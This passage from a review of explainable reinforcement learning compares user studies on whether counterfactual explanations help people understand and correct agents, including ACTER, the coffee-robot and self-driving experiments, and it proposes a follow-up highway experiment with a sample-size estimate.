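| Moved an object the recipe needs | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needs | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needs | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe doesn't need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference is large and significant in every row. People with the generated pictures also reported less mental effort, more satisfaction and more trust. They took about as long per failure as the others (3.55 minutes, compared with 3.68).

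However, the conditions favoured the pictures. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in surroundings that never changed, so it expected to find everything in its usual place. An agent trained in varied surroundings might not have such specific expectations. Participants could also keep the generated pictures in view and compare them with the snapshots. The last type of change is the most revealing, because people have no common-sense reason to suspect an object that the recipe doesn't need. Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people identified it. The researchers hope that such pictures will help people correct an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

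### What studies of action sequences have measured

The 2024 experiment with ACTER seems to be the latest direct test of whether explanations that change past actions help people correct an agent. Gajcin and colleagues used computed measures to evaluate their newer library, which can also change past actions.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) also relies on computed measures. It generates alternatives that depart from an agent's course and counts an explanation as successful if they turn out worse, for example by taking longer. In one task, a standard method for choosing which course to explain led to several alternatives that were shorter than the agent's course, and the paper calls such an explanation confusing or incorrect. But a shorter alternative is the most useful thing to find for someone who wants to correct the agent. Showing people only alternatives that make the agent look good could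 also give them too much confidence in it.

In 2023, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could work out a driving agent's preferences using COViz, which shows two courses of events side by side. Participants ranked how much the agent valued changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. In two studies, they did better when they also saw bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each action. The combination also worked better than the bars alone. This suggests that people can learn from comparing two courses of events, especially if they also learn what the agent values in them.

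*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses simulated alternatives, but turns them into sentences that explain a self-driving car's decisions. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the program goes back to a point before the decision, simulates 100 possible continuations and looks for what sets apart those in which the car changes lanes. It might answer that the change shortens the trip and, if the passenger then asks why, that the vehicle ahead is slowing down.

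In a survey of 200 people, these explanations received ratings about as high as the best ones written by other participants. People who answered questions about trust after reading explanations reported slightly more trust, by 0.11 points, than those who answered beforehand. They had read explanations by both people and the program, so the difference can't be attributed to the program's explanations alone. The survey also didn't ask anyone to predict what the car would do or to find a mistake.

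### Why the results differ

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the ACTER task may have been too complex, because participants had to connect several states and actions with a crash, whereas the studies of altered states showed one situation at a time. This could explain why both groups scored low. It explains less well why they scored the same, since both had to follow the same events and the alternative added little to read. The study didn't measure mental effort, but the coffee experiment did, and its extra pictures made the task feel easier.

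A lack of expertise is another possible reason, and Gajcin and Dusparic plan to test whether experts benefit more. But the people in the Pacman and coffee experiments weren't experts either, and they did better with explanations. Expertise may matter more for choosing an agent, which requires people to recognise a strategy and judge whether it suits the task.

The difference between training and test probably matters more, as a comparison of the four experiments suggests.

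| Experiment | Explanation in view during the test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTER, by Gajcin and Dusparic | No | Only the action to change | No measurable gain |
| RACCER, by Gajcin and Dusparic | No | Another method's altered states | Predictions 5 points better |
| Pacman, by Huber and colleagues | Yes | No explanation | Strategies clearer |
| Coffee, by Singh and colleagues | Yes | Video and snapshots alone | Causes much clearer |

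In both experiments where explanations had an advantage over no explanation, people could consult the explanations as they answered. In the ACTER test, participants instead had to apply lessons from earlier crashes, and the right action in each crash depends on where the other cars are. The researchers also chose unusual test crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented, whereas ACTER found an average of 2.36 such sequences per crash in its computational tests. The four experiments differ in other ways too, so the table can't prove that being able to consult the explanations made the difference.

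Studying only failures can also teach a false rule. For example, the manager might respond to a crowd by always sending the delivery robot down the long corridor. People who see only crashes may learn to change actions that are usually sensible.

False confidence could make all of this worse if it leads people to answer before thinking about a new situation. The ACTER ratings can't show whether that happened. People may have felt more confident only because the explanations were more detailed, without that confidence affecting their answers.

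### An experiment to separate the reasons

A new experiment could keep the highway task and randomly assign people to three groups. During training, one group would see only the crashes, another would also see the action to change, and the third would see the crashes, the action to change, and a better alternative. All three would also see some safe trips.

Everyone would then be tested on the same twelve new crashes. In six of them, the mistake would come just before the crash, and in the other six, several actions earlier. In each group of six, three crashes would closely resemble one from the training and three would not. The test would also include a few safe trips, to check whether people had learned to change actions that need no change.

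Participants would enter their corrections in the simulator, which would replay the trip with the other cars behaving as before. Any correction that prevented the crash would count, so the test could include crashes with more than one solution. Further replays with different traffic would show whether the correction had worked only by luck. After each answer, before seeing the replay, participants would estimate the chance that they were right.

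The possible reasons predict different results:

| Reason for the lack of benefit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Long sequences are too hard to compare | The alternative helps only when the mistake comes just before the crash |
| The lessons don't carry over to new situations | The alternative helps only with crashes like those in the training |
| Participants lack expertise | The alternative helps people who build such agents, but not other people |
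| The alternative creates false confidence | It raises people's estimates of their success more than their actual success |
| Neither explanation teaches anything | All three groups prevent equally many crashes |

Testing the role of expertise would require repeating the experiment with people who build such agents. A final part could let participants see the explanation of one crash while they answer a question it doesn't cover, such as whether the same correction would work if the car behind were faster. If people can answer this but can't correct new crashes, they understand the comparison but can't apply it elsewhere.

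The groups would have to be larger than in the ACTER study. Suppose that seeing alternatives raises the share of prevented crashes from 20% to 30%. If each person gives twelve answers, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the study would need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. It would need about 90 per group to detect a ten-point difference between the gains for early and late mistakes, or for familiar and unfamiliar crashes.
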